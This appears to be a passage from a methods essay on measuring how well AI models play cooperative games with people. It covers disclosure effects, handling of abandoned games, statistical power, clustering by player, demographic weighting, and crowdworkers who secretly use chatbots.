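*Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Ashktorab et al., 2020) studied 164 players of a word-association game. Players who believed their partner was human rated it as more likeable, intelligent and creative, and felt more rapport with it, than players who believed it was an AI. The two groups did not differ in win rate or in the number of turns they needed. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that disclosing whether a partner is an AI is more likely to distort ratings than win rates.

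This doesn't hold for every game. Scientific American describes a 2019 experiment in which nearly 700 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma with people or bots. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers told half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest. People cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, and Nature Asia reports that over time this cancelled out the bots' greater skill at winning cooperation. Telling 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no difference.

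In the two games, players have different reasons to care who their partner is. In the word game, both partners win or lose together, so trying less hard hurts the player too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain at the partner's expense and may feel less guilty about betraying a machine. If this explanation is right, disclosure should matter little in Iconary and a great deal in Diplomacy. No experiment has compared the two kinds of game directly.

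*Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) separated the partner's behaviour from the player's belief by varying both who the partner was and who players thought it was in a cooperative word game. This requires misleading some players, and the guidelines allow deception only if an ethics board approves it and the researchers explain it afterwards. A milder option is to say in the consent form that the partner may be a person or an AI, and to reveal which after the final ratings. Players can then give informed consent to the uncertainty, although some will guess correctly.

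### The primary outcome and unfinished games

Before the first game, researchers should name one primary outcome and register it publicly, along with the budget and the planned analysis. They can report other measures as secondary. Without a primary outcome set in advance, a study with 21 measures, like the 2021 Hanabi experiment, gives researchers too many chances to find one on which some agent comes out ahead.

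Rules for unfinished games can change the winner too. In this made-up example, players start 100 games with each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| games started | 100 | 100 |
| games abandoned | 5 | 20 |
| games won | 57 | 52 |
| win rate, finished games only | 60% | 65% |
| win rate, all games started | 57% | 52% |

If people abandon games because B frustrates them, excluding those games inflates B's results. The usual remedy, called an intention-to-treat analysis, is to count every game under the model it was randomly assigned to and to score abandoned games as losses. A server failure unrelated to the model is a fair reason to exclude a game, but a crash of the model itself should count as a loss.

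Researchers should write these rules down in advance, report how many games they excluded for each model, and show the result with and without those games. The exclusions may make little difference. Clark and colleagues removed one of TGuesser's 300 out-of-domain games because the human drawer ran out of time without drawing anything. Counting it as a loss would have lowered TGuesser's win rate from 62.9% to 62.7%.

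### How certain the Iconary gaps are

For two win rates, p₁ from n₁ games and p₂ from n₂ games, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

Top-quartile human guessers won 67.45% of 888 out-of-domain games, and TGuesser won 62.88% of 299. The human lead is 4.6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, which gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 11 points. The data are therefore compatible with a clear human advantage or a small advantage for TGuesser. For drawing, the top quartile won 62.73% of 939 games, and TDrawer won 41.67% of 300. The interval for that 21-point lead is about 15 to 27 points, so there is little doubt that the best human drawers were better than TDrawer.

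The way Clark and colleagues chose the top players adds a bias that the intervals don't account for. They ranked people by win rate in games between people, then used games between people as the human benchmark. If some of the same games served both purposes, the benchmark is too high, because players can reach the top quartile partly through luck in those games.

If everyone in a group has a true win rate of 54% and plays ten games, the top quarter will have won about 74% of their games by chance. With 100 games each, the top quarter would still average about 60%. In the next set of games, both top quarters would fall back to 54%.

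The bias in Iconary was probably much smaller than in the ten-game example. More than 900 people played almost 60,000 games, or about 130 per player, and some players really were better than others. The bias could still account for part of the 4.6-point lead at guessing, though hardly for the 21-point lead at drawing. The remedy is to choose the top players using one half of their games and calculate their win rate from the other half.

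### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose two models have true win rates of 60% and 65%. A study has 80% power if it would find a significant difference between them (p < 0.05) four times out of five. The number of games this requires for each model is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

Detecting a difference in win rates that is half as large takes about four times as many games, because the required number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. With Iconary's 300 games per model, the smallest difference a study could detect with 80% power is about 11 percentage points.

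The formula assumes that every game is independent, which is not true if each person plays several. Ten games by one skilled player say less about people in general than ten games by ten players. If each player contributes m games and the results of a player's games have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With ten games per player and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. At an average win rate of 60%, even this small correlation means that players' true win rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

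| True win rates | Games per model, one game per player | Games per model, ten games per player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 2,790 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 670 |
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 150 |

The last column applies when each model has a separate group of players. If every player plays five games with each model, differences in skill between players cancel out, and the factor falls from 1.9 to 1 − r, or 0.9. The first comparison would then need about 1,320 games per model instead of 2,790, and 265 players in total instead of about 560. This assumes that one model's advantage is the same for every player and that playing with one model doesn't affect later games with another.

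*Principles and Guidelines* recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early studies influence later work and false positives are hard to correct. If games are independent, this stricter threshold would raise the number needed from 1,470 to about 2,490.

Real studies are often smaller. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 110 people played ten games each, a study could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points between two models if each player met only one model, or about 8 points if each player met both. Both figures are larger than many differences that would matter to a company choosing between models.

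### When a few players supply most of the data

The required numbers rise further if some people play much more than others. In HanabiData, the public collection of people's games with Outer, Intentional and Full, two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays, and the median participant played two games.

Two people contributed 53% of the plays, so an average over all plays depends heavily on them. If they contributed equally, each had a weight of 26.5%. With respect to differences between players, this average is no more precise than one based on about seven equally active players (1 / (2 × 0.265²) ≈ 7.1).

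How results are weighted can reverse a ranking. Fukushima and colleagues' convention gap compares how risky people's plays looked with how often they failed. The gap was 3.9 points larger with Full than with Intentional when every play counted equally, but 0.3 points smaller when every participant counted equally, so the researchers don't rank the two. Each differed from Outer by much more, and that difference remained under both weightings.

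One remedy is to resample by player. A program draws 228 times at random from the 228 participants, allowing repeats, and includes all the plays of each person it draws. It recalculates the result, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the HanabiData gap, resampling participants instead of games doubled the interval's width. The method becomes unreliable when there are few players, or when one or two account for most of the plays.

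A mixed-effects model is the other common remedy. For a win probability p, it could have the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bM + player + item,

where M is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The player term allows for people who win more often with any model, and the item term allows for phrases that are harder with any model. The estimate of b then shows how much better A is for the same player and phrase. If A suits some people better than others, the researchers can let b vary between players too. They should also cap the number of games per player, since no analysis can recover information about people who hardly played.

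Clustering may affect Iconary as well. TGuesser's live advantage over TGuesser-IND, the version without adaptations for new words, was 8.9 points, with an interval of about 1 to 17 if the games were independent. If repeated play raised the variance by a factor of 1.9, the interval would widen to about −2 to 20 and include zero. Using the same phrases for both models narrows the interval, so only an analysis of the individual games could show whether it includes zero.

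### Credit and compensation within a pair

A large sample can measure a pair's success precisely without showing which partner is responsible for it. The usual remedy is to swap partners, so that the same people play with several AIs and each AI plays with several people. If an AI does well with nearly everyone, the success is probably due to the AI.

Swapping partners works less well if success depends on how well the two partners work together. In the tangram game, human pairs finished at 93% and pairs of GPT-5 copies at 99%. If each partner added a fixed amount to the score, a person and GPT-5 should have reached 96%, but they reached about 70%. This 26-point shortfall comes from the combination, and no statistical method can divide it fairly between the person and the AI. Reading the failed games, as Clark and colleagues did, can at least show what went wrong.

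People also work harder when their partner is weak, as human directors did in the basket task, so a poor AI can still have a respectable win rate. The remedy is to measure effort too. The guidelines recommend recording active time, idle time and the number of revisions, and a study of conversation would also count words and turns. A tight limit on turns also helps, because a pair that has to clear up many misunderstandings will run out. But these measures may miss a person's extra concentration.

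### Items that are too easy, players who are too similar

Playing more games does little to improve a test that almost every model passes. On Iconary's in-domain phrases, TGuesser and TGuesser-IND both won more than 95% of games. It would take about 1,140 games per model to distinguish a true win rate of 96% from one of 98%, and the result would still show little about how the models handle anything difficult.

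Researchers can catch this in a pilot and replace some items with harder ones. They can also use a finer measure, such as success within five guesses, where both models still had room to improve. They have to choose before the main test, for the same reason they have to choose the budget before it.

The players may also differ from the people who will use the system. Crowdworkers, for example, tend to be comfortable with computers and used to following instructions. The best remedy is to recruit the intended users, but where that isn't possible, researchers can weight the results by group. Suppose under-40s make up 70% of the players but only 40% of the intended users, and they win 70% of their games while older people win 50%. The raw win rate is 64%, but the estimate for the intended users is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

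*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to match its results to census data. More than 23,000 people from 22 demographic groups compared 28 language models. The study measured preferences, but the method would work for win rates too.

Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and only for groups with enough players. Seshadri and colleagues found differences between speakers of two varieties of English, so age and sex alone seem too few characteristics to weight by. Weighting also cannot make up for the absence of people who never use recruitment sites. The guidelines estimate that studying whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to study the effect itself.

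### Participants who secretly use AI

A live-partner evaluation depends on the partner being a person. If players pass the AI's messages to a chatbot and send back its answers, the researchers are measuring cross-play between AIs without knowing it.

Most of the evidence on how often study participants use AI to answer comes from surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) asked 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. On Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, 8% of participants in the basic version of the survey probably used AI. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was 83.7%. The researchers could not confirm individual cases.

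*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, based on keystroke data from 928 people. About 9% had probably used AI or other outside help, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. The researchers estimate that undetected cheating at this level can raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

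Other estimates are higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes batches in which up to 45% of submissions clearly involved a language model. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work. That figure covers all their past surveys, so the rate in any one study could be much lower.

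When players secretly use a chatbot, the error in the measured win rate depends on how much better the AI does with another AI than with a person. Suppose a model wins 50% of games with people and 90% with a chatbot. If 9% of players secretly use the chatbot, the measured win rate is 0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 90%, or 53.6%. At the rate of chatbot use that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, it would be above 83%. Running more games would reduce the random error but not this bias.

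Fully automated participants seem to be a smaller problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, but in 1% or less elsewhere. Most of these agents looked more like older bots than language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had an effect several times as large. Researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* also worry more about careless people than about bots.

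Companies that recruit study participants have a stake in findings about chatbots in survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study with reassuring results has two authors who work for one such company, Prolific, and a third who used to advise it, although an outside expert called the analysis rigorous.

The available remedies are partial:

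- Choose the platform carefully. No other measure in Xu and Malkin's study was associated with such a large difference.
- Ask people not to use AI. On Prolific, this coincided with a fall from four suspected users out of 50 to none. Those numbers are too small to show that the request worked.
- Block copying and pasting. On Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some had apparently disabled the recording software.
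- Record typing and switches between windows. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* does this for surveys, and the company says that 98.7% of the answers it flags really involve AI.

These checks may work less well in games. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people retype a chatbot's answers in a survey, because it saves no time. But a guess in Iconary is only a few words long, so a player could photograph the drawing with a phone, ask a chatbot and type its guess, and the researchers' software would record nothing unusual. A short time limit makes this harder. For a firmer check, researchers can have some players play in a laboratory or on a supervised video call and compare their win rates with those of the unsupervised players.

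Removing suspected cheaters can create a new bias. If a confusing model leads more players to ask a chatbot for help, excluding them removes the people who had the most trouble with that model. The exclusion rule therefore has to be the same for every model, and readers need to see the results with and without the excluded players.

### Cost and obsolete models

Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour. At that rate, with four-minute Iconary games, the comparison of 60% and 65% would take up to 372 hours of play and cost about $5,600 with separate groups, or about $2,600 if the same players played with both models. Games between two people cost twice as much because researchers have to pay both. Screening models with simulated users first would lower the cost.

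*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people should describe in detail what participants do, and that seeking statistical power makes no sense. This is reasonable if the purpose is to learn how people use a system or why they fail with it. Ten carefully observed games may reveal more about that than the win rate from a thousand, but they can't show which of two similar models people would win with more often.

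Even a well-funded study may describe models that nobody uses any more. All the major providers released new models after Xu and Malkin collected their data and before they finished analysing it. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) asks why anyone should care whether an obsolete version of GPT is better than an obsolete version of Gemini.

A provider may also update a model in the middle of a study, so early and late players meet different partners. Using a fixed, dated version prevents this, as long as the provider keeps it available. The results will still go out of date as new models appear, because an old ranking can't be applied to them.

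Researchers can look for results that are likely to hold for newer models. Reiter recommends testing several models for behaviour they share, since a problem that appears in all of them may be general. Publishing the items, software and instructions lets others repeat the test with newer models. Each repetition should include one model from the earlier study, preferably one whose weights are public so that no company can withdraw it. If people's win rate with that model has changed, the players or the conditions have changed, and the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.
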